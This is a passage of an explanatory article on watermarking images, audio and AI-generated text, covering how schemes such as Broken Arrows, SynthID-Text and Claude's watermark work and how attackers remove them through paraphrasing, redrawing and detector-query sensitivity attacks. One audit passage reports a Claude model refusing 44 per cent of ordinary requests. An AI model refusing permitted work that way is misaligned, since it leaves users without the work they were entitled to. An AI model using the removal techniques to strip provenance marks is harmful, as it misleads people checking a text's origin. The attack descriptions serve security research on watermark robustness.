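The embedder first breaks the picture into wavelets, components that describe detail at different sizes and positions. Using the key, it combines tens of thousands of these components into a short list of numbers, which one can imagine as an arrow in a space with a hundred or more dimensions. The key also fixes several secret directions in that space, each with a cone around it. The embedder chooses the cone nearest to the picture's arrow and alters the picture so that the arrow moves deep inside. To test a file, the detector recalculates the arrow and measures its angle from the secret directions:

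cos θ = |r · k| / ‖r‖

Here *r* is the picture's arrow, ‖*r*‖ is its length, and *k* is a secret direction of length 1. In so many dimensions, an unrelated arrow is almost always close to perpendicular to any given direction, so the cones can be wide without causing many false alarms. With 128 dimensions, 50 cones and a false alarm rate of one in a million, the arrow only has to be within about 62 degrees of a secret direction or its opposite. Darkening a picture shortens the arrow but barely changes its direction.

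Furon and Bas tested the design on 2,000 pictures, with a mark at 43 decibels and fewer than three false alarms in a million. They also randomised the shape of the detection regions so that attackers who probe them would learn less.

The mark proved very robust in the first round of the contest. In later rounds, attackers received a large collection of pictures marked with the same key and found security flaws. Quiring and Rieck (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, later showed that such a collection can help an attacker who knows nothing about the design. They trained a small neural network to distinguish 13,050 marked pictures from 13,050 unmarked ones. It was right only 75 to 87 per cent of the time on new pictures. They altered each test picture until their network classified it as unmarked with high confidence, then checked it with the real detector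 and altered it further if the mark was still there.

This attack removed the mark from all 450 test pictures. The average quality was 35.60 decibels on one set and 38.79 on the other, which Quiring and Rieck call comparable to the contest's results. Attacks designed specifically for Broken Arrows damaged the pictures less. An imperfect copy of the detector was enough to remove the mark, just as an imperfect copy of the pattern is enough to remove a spread-spectrum mark.

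### How developers train a watermark

Research on watermarks slackened in the 2010s and revived with generative AI, as Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, shows by counting papers. By then the way of designing them had changed. Furon and Bas chose every step of Broken Arrows by hand. Newer schemes learn most of their steps from examples, following a recipe that Gesny and Giboulot trace to HiDDeN, a system from 2018. In outline, it works as follows:

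1. A neural network called the encoder takes a picture and a random message, and produces a slightly altered picture.
2. A program damages the altered picture at random. It may crop, rotate, blur or compress it, or do several of these at once.
3. A second network, the decoder, receives only the damaged picture and produces one number for each bit of the message, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0.
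4. The program calculates a penalty, which rises with the number and size of the decoder's errors and with the visible difference between the original and the marked picture.
5. It calculates how each setting in the two networks contributed to the penalty, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and starts again with another picture.

The penalty in the fourth step has the form

penalty = message error + λ × visible change

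where the developer chooses λ. A large value gives a fainter mark, and a small value gives one that survives more damage.

Because the program adjusts both networks together, the encoder ends up producing patterns that the decoder can still read after the simulated damage. A hand-built detector has to search each picture for the position where a fixed pattern lines up. A trained system handles alignment during training, because every crop or rotation that causes a misreading adds to the penalty. Gesny and Giboulot add that developers can make any scheme more resistant to cropping and rotation by dividing the picture into patches, as SynthID does, or by adding a separate method of realigning it.

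SynthID's image version and Meta's VideoSeal are both post-hoc schemes that use an encoder and a decoder of this general kind. Gowal and colleagues explain that SynthID's encoder must meet strict limits on quality and speed because it runs on everything Google's services produce. Google also had to decide what counts as a positive result and when the detector should return no verdict.

Developers can train a decoder to cope with rotation even when the mark is added after generation. Cao and colleagues still describe such marks as vulnerable to geometric changes. That is a fair criticism of the schemes StirMark defeated, but those schemes were weak because of how their detectors searched for the pattern.

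Training does much less for security. The program can imitate accidents by drawing changes at random, and a low average penalty means that the mark survives most of them. An attacker looks for the change that best removes the mark from one particular picture. Random sampling will almost never produce that change, because a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour picture has more than three million values to alter. Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues write in *Neural Watermarking* that developers can easily add robustness to the penalty, but that nobody yet knows how to add security.

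### An old watermark against two new ones

Gesny and Giboulot tested whether the trained schemes had improved on Broken Arrows. They took 200 ordinary photographs, resized them to 1,024 pixels square, and marked them with Broken Arrows, VideoSeal and TrustMark, another neural scheme. They scaled every mark to 42 decibels, so that no scheme had the advantage of making larger changes, and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

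VideoSeal normally reads out a 256-bit message, and TrustMark a 100-bit one. To make all three schemes comparable, the researchers treated the decoders' raw outputs as a vector, chose a secret direction for each picture, and measured the angle between the two, as Broken Arrows does. They then attacked the marks with four levels of knowledge and recorded, in decibels, how much each attack changed the marked picture. The typical pixel changes by a quarter of a grey level at 60 decibels, by two levels at 42, by two and a half at 40, and by eight at 30.

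With full knowledge of the neural detectors, the attacker could calculate which small change would lower the score fastest. This erased the marks at close to 60 decibels, the equivalent of changing one pixel value in 15 by a single grey level. The change was about an eighth of the size of the mark it removed. Removing the Broken Arrows mark from every picture required ten times as much change per pixel, at around 40 decibels, even though the researchers had given the attacker its key and the best possible attack.

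Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to blind spots in neural networks. A network learns from a limited set of pictures, and close to almost any marked picture there are slightly different ones that it misclassifies. The geometry of Broken Arrows leaves no such blind spots, so an attacker has to change a picture enough to move it all the way out of the cone-shaped region that the detector treats as marked.

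In the detector-query attack, the attacker submitted 2,000 versions of each picture and saw only whether the detector still found the mark. To succeed on every picture, the attack had to distort pictures marked with Broken Arrows by nearly 15 decibels more than those marked with the neural schemes, which is more than five times as much change per pixel. This surprised the researchers, because the attack suits detectors like that of Broken Arrows. The search began from a more distorted picture than with VideoSeal, and 2,000 queries were not enough to make up the difference.

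Without access to the real detector, the attacker used one of two substitutes. The first attack was guided by the score of a separate network trained to rate some pictures above others. It worked better than the second attack against TrustMark. It had less effect on VideoSeal and none on Broken Arrows. The second attack repeatedly shrank the picture and passed it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, until the picture had changed by a set amount.

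Broken Arrows was the most secure of the three when the attacked picture had to stay at or above 35 decibels, but VideoSeal did better when the attacker could accept more damage. The autoencoder discards medium-scale detail, which is where Broken Arrows puts much of its signal. The designers of Broken Arrows could move the signal to coarser features, but that would introduce artefacts.

The level with no feedback included both accidental damage and blind attempts at removal. Of the ordinary operations the researchers tried, only JPEG compression at quality 5, far harsher than normal use, had any effect. They also tried the autoencoder and a diffusion model that redraws the picture. All three marks survived until the image quality had dropped to 30 decibels or lower. VideoSeal was slightly more robust than Broken Arrows, and TrustMark was the weakest because it could not withstand the harsh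 compression.

Eighteen years of work had therefore made watermarks little more robust to compression and similar damage, and much less secure against anyone with the detector. That conclusion is limited because Gesny and Giboulot did not test crops, rotations or other geometric changes, which modern methods typically handle and which were the old methods' greatest weakness. They also tested only whether a mark was present, although developers built the neural schemes to carry long messages.

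Using a new key for every picture also matters. The worst flaws in Broken Arrows appeared when attackers could study thousands of pictures marked with the same key. A provider that had to test files without knowing which picture they came from would find it hard to keep a separate key for each one, and a shared key would expose it to the kind of attack that Quiring and Rieck carried out.

Broken Arrows does not represent every hand-built scheme. Westfeld erased the hand-built mark in the first BOWS contest at 58 decibels using only the detector's answers, though he used fifty times as many queries as the 2026 test allowed. Furon and Bas designed Broken Arrows after that contest, with this kind of attacker in mind. The comparison is good evidence that a designer who plans for an attacker can do better than one who trains only against accidental damage.

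A provider that keeps its detector private avoids the full-knowledge attack, where the neural schemes did worst. Google keeps its detector private, although it accepts queries through a public website. Meta published VideoSeal, so an attacker can download its detector.

### Removal without the detector

Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, challenged entrants to remove watermarks from images. It took entries from 16 September to 7 November and offered $6,000 in prizes. Entrants knew which watermarking method had been used in one track but not in the other, because companies commonly keep their methods confidential. According to NeurIPS, the scoring rewarded image quality as well as removal.

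When the winning team knew the watermarking method, it passed each picture through an autoencoder adjusted to that picture, then repaired the colours and contrast. When it did not know the method, it first sorted the pictures into groups by the traces the watermarks had left in the pixels or frequencies. It then used a diffusion model to add a controlled amount of noise to each picture and redraw it, guided by a caption from ChatGPT. The team reported removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with a negligible effect on quality.

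Redrawing works against hidden watermarks because designers have to put the signal in details that viewers don't notice. A diffusion model reconstructs a plausible picture from a noisy one, keeping the shapes, colours and textures that a viewer would recognise, and it can do this without restoring the signal accurately.

This seems to conflict with Gesny and Giboulot's finding that redrawing erased marks only at 30 decibels or below, but the contest and their comparison measured quality differently. PSNR falls when a redrawn leaf or strand of hair is in a slightly different place, just as it fell with Westfeld's one-pixel shift, so a picture that scores 30 decibels after redrawing may look excellent. A low PSNR therefore overstates the damage for someone who only wants a convincing picture.

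Kassis and Hengartner's UnMarker (2025) also works without the detector or any knowledge of the scheme. They reasoned that a mark must be in the strengths of a picture's frequencies to survive cropping and compression, so they wrote a program that disturbs those strengths while limiting the visible change. The most resistant schemes they tested alter the structure of the picture itself, and even for those the best detection rate fell to 43 per cent. That rate would still be useful to a firm filtering millions of pictures, but an editor could learn very little from the absence of a mark in a single suspicious photograph.

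All of these attacks require some effort and skill. Watermarks designed to survive ordinary handling, such as cropping a picture or posting it to a website that compresses it, usually do.

### Sound

In 1997 the music industry's international federation, the IFPI, published requirements for an audio watermark. The mark had to carry 20 bits a second and survive two conversions to an analogue signal and back, a speed change of up to 10 per cent, compression, added noise, and a second mark from the same system. It also had to be impossible to remove by any other means without ruining the sound. Petitcolas and colleagues thought any system that attempted all of this would fail, because a mark that robust would carry far too little data.

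One of the few early designs to survive their deletion of samples was echo hiding, which adds a copy of the sound about a millisecond later. The copy works best at about 0.8 times the strength of the original, and listeners miss it because the delay is so short. An echo moves along with the sound it repeats, so small shifts in timing do it little harm. Verance's mark in the SDMI contest used echoes as well. The Cambridge group defeated echo hiding by looking for the trace that an echo leaves in the frequencies. If the delay is τ and the echo has α times the strength of the original, the power at each frequency *f* is multiplied by

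1 + 2α cos(2πfτ) + α²

which rises and falls at regular intervals. A delay of one millisecond produces a peak every 1,000 hertz. The researchers measured the spacing to find the delay, subtracted an echo of roughly the right strength, and adjusted their estimate until they could detect no echo in what remained. Echo hiding was robust against the accident of lost alignment, but it gave way to people who studied how it worked.

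Developers now train audio watermarks much as they train image watermarks. Fernandez helped develop one for speech that identifies which sections of a recording carry the mark. This helps when somebody inserts a cloned sentence into a genuine interview, because most of the recording would be unmarked and a single verdict on the whole file would be misleading.

Audio watermarks could already survive ordinary handling before neural networks. Cinavia's mark survived compression, re-encoding and probably recording by a microphone in a cinema. The evidence on deliberate removal is less encouraging. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) cites 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues as showing that current audio marks are very vulnerable and that more robust ones are needed. Kherraz argues that cameras and microphones should sign genuine recordings instead, and gives no failure rates, so the citation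 is better evidence that the marks are vulnerable than of how vulnerable they are. It agrees with the results for images, where training protects a mark against the kinds of damage that developers simulate, but much less against an attacker who chooses a different kind.

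## How is a watermark put into AI text, and what wipes it out?

Providers watermark AI text while the model is writing it, by influencing its choices between words that would work equally well. They do this because finished text is harder to alter unnoticed than a picture. A program can slightly change a picture's millions of brightness values without anyone noticing, but changing a letter in text creates a misspelling, and changing a word may alter the meaning. The watermark survives copying and pasting and some editing, but another AI model can usually erase it by rewording the text.

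### How a model chooses its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

*T* is the temperature, and lowering it raises the probability of the most likely tokens. A program called the sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new scores for the next token.

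Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, gives the example of a text that begins "The weather today is cold and", which a model might continue with "grey" (probability 0.50), "overcast" (0.30), "gloomy" (0.15) or "cloudy" (0.05). An ordinary sampler picks one using a random number. A watermarking sampler instead uses numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recalculate them and check whether the words in a text match them more often than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game from a list of its moves.

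### Aaronson's keyed randomness

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the earliest of the three main designs in 2022. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens produce a number *u* between 0 and 1. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of

u^(1/p)

Suppose *u* is 0.4 for "grey", 0.8 for "overcast", 0.5 for "gloomy" and 0.1 for "cloudy". The results are 0.16, 0.48, 0.01 and almost 0, so the sampler picks "overcast", even though "grey" was more likely.

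Over many contexts, a token to which the model gives probability p still wins exactly that share of the time. The chance that its result is below x is x^p. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all their results are below x is x^(1 − p). Integrating over all possible values of the winning result gives the token a total chance of p.

To test a text, the detector recalculates *u* for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − *u*). Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that these values average 1 in unmarked text. Marked text scores higher because the sampler favoured large values of *u*; "overcast", for example, contributes 1.6.

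*MirrorMark* (2026) points out that under this rule the same prompt and key always produce the same token, so a user who asked for a second attempt at a poem would get the first one back.

### The green list

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simpler design with a stronger signal. At each step, the sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, typically of equal size. It then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. This multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ before the sampler rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

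With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are green, their combined probability rises from 35 to 80 per cent. The detector only has to count green tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text it should find about 100, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected number.

The bonus changes the model's probabilities even when they are averaged over different green lists. If one word has a probability of 90 per cent and its only rival has 10, each can be green or red, which gives four equally likely combinations. The first word's average probability across them falls to 83 per cent. The green list therefore makes the model choose less likely words more often, and a larger bonus strengthens this effect.

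### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's design, SynthID-Text, makes candidate words compete. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. The key and the last four tokens give every token in the vocabulary a random bit, 0 or 1, for each round of the tournament. In Raschka's three-round example, the bits are:

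| Word | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler draws eight candidate words according to the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the word with the higher bit wins, and a coin toss breaks ties.

1. In round 1, "cloudy" ties with "grey" and wins the toss. "Grey" beats "overcast". "Gloomy" ties with "overcast", which wins the toss. The last pair is "grey" against "grey".
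2. In round 2, "cloudy" and "grey" tie, and "grey" wins the toss. "Overcast" beats the other "grey".
3. In round 3, "grey" beats "overcast", and the sampler writes "grey".

Google generally used 30 rounds in its tests. Drawing a separate candidate for every place would take more than a billion draws per token, but software can calculate each round's effect on the probabilities directly. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

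new p = p × (1 + g − G)

Here *g* is the token's bit and *G* is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. In round 1 of the example, G is 0.55, so "grey" rises from 0.50 to 0.725 and "overcast" falls from 0.30 to 0.135. After all three rounds, "grey" reaches 0.82. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30-round calculation slowed writing by 0.57 per cent.

### What "unchanged on average" covers

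If every first-round bit in the example were reversed, "grey" would fall from 0.50 to 0.275 instead of rising to 0.725. The two results average to 0.50, the original probability. The same holds for every token, because *g* and *G* both average one half over random bits and cancel. Tournaments with two competitors in each match therefore leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as Aaronson's rule does. Google also describes a version with more competitors, which gives a stronger mark but somewhat lower quality.

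The average runs over many random seeds, but a provider with one fixed key has only one seed for each context, so the watermark favors the same words every time they follow the same four tokens. If those tokens recurred within an answer, the repeated bias could send the model into a loop, so SynthID-Text leaves out the mark whenever a context repeats. Dathathri and colleagues show that skipping repeated contexts extends the guarantee from single tokens to a whole response.

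The watermark makes answers to the same prompt more alike than they would be without it, a drawback that Google's researchers accept. This will hardly matter to someone who wants one email, but Blopig suggests measuring the effect for scientists who generate many candidates and compare them.

### Testing a text

The simplest SynthID-Text detector recalculates the bits of every token and averages them:

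score = (sum of all bits) / (m × n)

where *m* is the number of rounds and *n* the number of tokens. In unmarked text each bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the score averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√(mn). With 30 rounds and 200 tokens there are 6,000 bits and the standard deviation is about 0.0065. A score of 0.53 lies 4.6 deviations out, which unmarked text would reach about twice in a million tries. With 50 tokens the standard deviation is 0.013, and the same score lies only 2.3 deviations out. About one unmarked text in a hundred would reach it.

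These figures hold only if all the bits are independent, like separate coin tosses. Repeated text breaks this independence, because the same run of five tokens produces the same bits for its last token each time. A 200-token passage made of one 50-token block of boilerplate used four times holds little more evidence than the block alone. For that passage, a score of 0.53 would have a false alarm rate of about one in a hundred, although the formula gives two in a million. Detectors can avoid this error by counting each repeated run once.

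How far marked text rises above 0.5 depends on how much choice the model had. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, use Google's result for one round:

expected bit = (3 − C) / 4

*C* is the chance that two independent draws from the model's probabilities give the same token. In the weather example, *C* is 0.365, so the winning word has a 1 in the first round 66 per cent of the time, averaged over keys. When one word has a probability of 98 per cent, the figure is 51 per cent, barely above chance.

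Each round also leaves less choice for the next. In the example, a fourth round would favour a 1 only 58 per cent of the time. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that this decline occurs in all existing layered designs that preserve the probabilities. Once a single word holds nearly all the probability, further rounds add random 0s and 1s to the average but no evidence.

Omidi and colleagues prove that, with the simple average, adding rounds improves detection at first and then worsens it. On Google's Gemma-7B model, with 100-token texts and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate rose from 4 per cent with one round to 88 per cent with 28, then fell to 1 per cent by 100 rounds. Dilution alone should have left it at roughly 30 per cent, so the theory does not explain the whole drop.

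They also report an attack that passes marked output through extra rounds, which takes many requests per token. Detection using the simple average score fell to 5 per cent or less on three models. But the average score fell from 0.548 to 0.486, and diluting the watermark cannot take a score below 0.5, the score of unmarked text. Until the drop has another explanation, no one can say whether the attack would work against a provider's detector.

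A better score avoids the weakness. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes Google's weighted average, which gives later rounds less weight. A Bayesian score goes further by comparing how probable the observed bits are in marked and in unmarked text. The Bayesian score takes more computation, but Omidi and colleagues prove that extra rounds never make it worse. Google used it in its main tests, so the weakness mostly affects people who build their own simple detectors.

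Even with the better score, SynthID-Text detects long answers more reliably than short ones. Omidi and colleagues report that in Google's tests it detected 85 per cent of 400-token answers at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the best rival design. With 50-token answers, it detected about 30 per cent at most.

### The mark in Claude's text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would watermark all their text. It said the method is a version of SynthID-Text but has not published the settings.

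The limits the company describes follow from the arithmetic. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the sampler has no other word to choose. Much of a computer program is just as constrained, although its comments leave some freedom. Short passages contain too few choices to test. When Claude corrects the grammar of a person's essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few corrections for the mark to be detected.

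A translation is different, because Claude chooses every word of it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices using Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI text. According to Anthropic, this is true of translations but much less true of light corrections.

Anthropic has also been adding the mark to models released before August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six that may not carry it reliably when a user changes the sampling settings temperature, top_k or top_p: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3. Top_k limits sampling to the *k* most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability. Google's method works at any temperature above zero and with any top_k of at least two, so the problem probably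 comes from how Anthropic fitted the mark to these models.

People without the key have had trouble confirming even that the watermark is there. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) looked for the stable preferences that a fixed key creates. The audit asked Claude Fable 5.1 to write a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The probability of the favoured fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the number's last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic listed at the time as unmarked.

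That looks like a watermark, but Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. These refusals broke the audit's own rules, so the planned verdict was "inconclusive". An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59 in a similar test. The best evidence came later, after Anthropic listed the two other models as marked. One of them showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests.

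### Does the mark make the writing worse?

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested on live users whether it affected the quality of Gemini's responses. It sent some queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

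These results did not satisfy many of Claude's users. The technology writer John Gruber set the strictest standard in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), calling it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. No opinion survey can prove that the loss is zero. The mathematical guarantee comes closer to meeting Gruber's demand, since a single response is no more likely to contain a poor word than it would be without the watermark. But Anthropic has not confirmed that it uses the configuration the guarantee covers.

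Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public SynthID-Text software on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. In prose, the mark had no more effect than changing the random seed. In code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection stayed close to chance. If the drop in that one model is typical, marking code makes it slightly less correct and provides almost no evidence that AI wrote it. Anthropic says the effect on Claude's code is negligible, but neither Anthropic nor Google has released matched outputs with and without the mark.

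Some users also feared that the mark identifies them. Anthropic says the mark carries no identifying information, and the published method adds none. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could still identify customers by giving each one a separate key and checking which key matches the text. Outsiders cannot tell from the text whether a provider does this.

Some other users thought the mark was useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it oppressive because they believed it was permanent. A tool advertised as able to remove it received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

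### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Cropping ruined many early image watermarks because the detector could no longer align with the mark. SynthID-Text avoids this problem by using neighbouring words for alignment. If someone deletes a paragraph, the detector realigns after four tokens.

Because of the same dependence, a line edit spread across a text can weaken the watermark much more than rewriting one sentence. Changing one token alters its own bits and those of the next four, whose seeds depend on it. Suppose a 200-token text scores 0.53. If an editor replaces 20 tokens in a row, the edits disturb 24 positions, and the score stays about 4.1 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If the editor replaces every tenth token instead, the edits disturb about 100 positions, and the score drops to 2.3 standard deviations above that average.

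Paraphrasing changes words throughout. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, had GPT-4.1-mini rework marked passages written by two open models from two collections of prompts. This table gives the percentage of marked texts detected at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, with the lowest and highest of the four results:

| Design | Unedited | Reworded | Reworded to avoid the original's words | Translated and back |
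|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100 | 56–78 | 27–46 | 54–67 |
| Aaronson's rule | 99–100 | 25–42 | 12–17 | 30–59 |
| SynthID-Text | 99–100 | 24–44 | 10–25 | 13–53 |
| SAMark | 94–99 | 78–93 | 73–90 | 82–88 |

Asking an ordinary AI model to reword a passage removed SynthID-Text's mark more often than not. The green-list mark survived better, but in all four comparisons an AI judge ranked green-list text below unmarked text and SynthID-Text's output above it. SynthID-Text's mark is unlikely to improve prose, so small differences in such rankings mean little.

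Lighter rewriting leaves more of the watermark to detect. *TTMark* (2026) rephrased only 30 per cent of each passage and tested a version of SynthID-Text that also hides a signal in pairs of tokens. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, this version raised detection by 13.3 percentage points after rephrasing and by 12.3 after translation into another language and back.

Tamim and Khan (2026) report a much worse result in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. Paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text's watermark in 58 of 59 cases. However, all 59 paraphrases came from just six texts, because the detector had missed the watermark in the other 24 of the 30 marked originals before anyone edited them.

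Tamim and Khan's settings explain some of those misses. Their detector reported a mark only above 0.53, regardless of the text's length, and classed scores between 0.47 and 0.53 as uncertain. Their text came from a model trained to follow instructions, which can leave fewer word choices open than in the untuned models that Huo and colleagues used. The study is weak evidence of how a well-calibrated detector would perform, but it shows that a 99 per cent detection rate on one model may not carry over to another. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger comparison from 2025, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent. One pass through ChatGPT cut detection to below 30 per cent for all ten methods in that comparison.

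SAMark survives paraphrasing better because it marks the meaning of whole sentences. The sampler writes up to 64 candidate sentences, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and chooses among those whose numbers fall in a secret region. A reworded sentence usually stays in the same region, even if the paraphraser also moves it elsewhere in the text. The method generates about 47 tokens for every one that the reader sees, which is a lot of extra computation for a service with millions of users.

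Thresholds for marks tied to meaning also need to be set carefully. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested such a design on text translated into German and French, using thresholds set on English. According to the paper, translation may shift the scores of unmarked text too, so a threshold that falsely flags one in a hundred unmarked English texts may flag more in German.

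## What can an attacker learn from a detector?

An attacker who can query a detector enough times can work out the secret pattern of a simple watermark, even if the detector only answers yes or no. Contestants in SDMI's online test mostly used its detector to check whether an attack had worked, not to recover the pattern. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described this danger in 1997. *Watermark Estimation through Detector Analysis* (Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk, 1998) extended earlier work at Philips Research on recovering a pattern this way. Engineers call the method the sensitivity attack.

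### Reading the pattern from yes and no

The most useful files to test are those that score almost exactly at the threshold, because a tiny change can then flip the answer. Suppose a file has only four values, 6, 3, −2 and −3, and the secret pattern is +1, −1, −1, +1. The score is (6 − 3 + 2 − 3) / 4, or 0.5. The detector reports a mark at 0.5 or above, so this file only just passes. The attacker, who knows neither the pattern nor the score, raises one value at a time by 1 and tests the result:

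| Value raised | New score | Detector's answer | Sign in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | mark | + |
| 3 | 0.25 | no mark | − |
| −2 | 0.25 | no mark | − |
| −3 | 0.75 | mark | + |

Four tests reveal the whole pattern, although there are 16 ways to arrange four signs. The attacker can work out each sign separately because the score is a sum, so each value's effect on it doesn't depend on the other signs. In the earlier example of 10,000 values, 10,000 tests reveal every sign, although the number of possible patterns has more than 3,000 digits.

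The attacker also needs about ten tests to get close to the threshold. Fading a marked picture towards plain grey lowers its score in proportion, and each test halves the range that contains the right amount of fading. After ten tests, the score is within 0.001 of the threshold. Raising one value by 20 then moves the score by 0.002, which is enough to flip the detector's answer.

Removing the mark takes fewer tests than recovering the entire pattern, which can't take many fewer than 10,000 because each answer provides at most one bit. An attacker who knows 4,000 of the signs can lower the score from 1 to about 0 by moving those values by 2.5 against the pattern. The altered picture is 44 decibels from the marked one, a smaller change than the marks made in the 2026 comparison of image schemes.

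An attacker can also change every value at once, up or down at random, and repeat this many times. Changes that keep the mark agree with the pattern slightly more often than those that lose it, so averaging them gradually reveals the pattern. In the example, about 3,000 tests produce an estimate with a correlation of 0.4, which Cox and colleagues considered enough to remove a mark. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) used the law of large numbers to prove that one of Kalker's methods converges on the answer. It also introduced a method that needs at most n + 1 steps for a signal of n values.

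### Detectors with curved boundaries

The files that score exactly at the threshold form a boundary between marked and unmarked files. In the example this boundary is flat, so the shortest way across it is in the same direction for every file, and that direction is the secret pattern. Designs such as Broken Arrows have a curved boundary, so the shortest way across differs from file to file.

In *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (2006), Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González extended the sensitivity attack to most known watermarking methods. Until then, according to the paper, it had mainly threatened spread-spectrum marks. The extended attack uses only the detector's yes-or-no answers and requires no knowledge of its formula. A small piece of a smooth curved surface is nearly flat, so the attacker can measure the slope of the boundary between marked and unmarked files near one file,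 use it to estimate where the closest unmarked version lies, move there and measure again. The number of tests in each round grows with the number of values measured, so the attack needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. The same method can create a forgery by pushing an unmarked file across the boundary.

This attack produces one clean file rather than a key that works on every file, but one clean file is all many attackers want. Measuring all three million values of a large colour picture would still be slow. Attackers can use fewer tests by measuring values in groups or by searching in a limited number of random directions. The attacks on image marks in 2026 needed only 2,000 queries per picture, although they damaged pictures more visibly with some marking schemes than with others.

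### Defences and what they cost

Providers can reduce what each query reveals by reporting only yes or no. A detector that displays its score lets an attacker measure the effect of a change on any file without first finding the threshold. Hiding the score also makes the detector less useful to honest users, because a journalist can no longer tell an overwhelming result from a borderline one.

Another option is to make the answers near the threshold random. Suppose the chance of a positive answer rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.4 to certainty at 0.6. Raising one value by 20 then changes that chance by only one percentage point, and the attacker needs about 700 tests, instead of one, to be 70 per cent sure of a single sign. But the randomness barely slows an attacker who raises or lowers every value by 10 at random. Such changes typically move the score by 0.1, half the width of the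 random zone, so averaging takes only a third more tests than before. People who submit damaged files that score in that zone also get an arbitrary answer.

Designers can also choose a detection formula that reveals less. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, treat this as a game in which the designer picks a detector and the attacker then picks the most informative test files. In their image example, the most accurate detector leaked nearly eight times as much information per measurement as a slightly less accurate one. For a picture described by 2,000 frequency components, choosing the less revealing detector raises their upper limit on the error rate from 0.8 to 1.9 in a million. The designer gives up little accuracy, but the attacker needs only about eight times as many tests, and a program can run 80,000 tests almost as easily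 as 10,000.

Limits on the number of queries hinder such programs more directly. The first BOWS contest began with a daily limit for this reason, and Google bars bulk queries on its public site. These limits also inconvenience honest users with many files to check, such as newsrooms and social networks, and attackers may be able to avoid them by opening more accounts. Query limits give little protection to short items with few places to change. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) considers a piece of watermarked code with 10 to 30 places that someone could alter without breaking it. An attacker can change these one at a time and test after each change, so removing the watermark takes a few dozen queries at most.

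A provider that keeps records can try to recognise an attack in progress. An attacker searching for the detector's threshold submits a long run of nearly identical files, which ordinary visitors rarely do. In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017) designed a second layer of detection that looks for such searches. They then analysed the contest between this layer and an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

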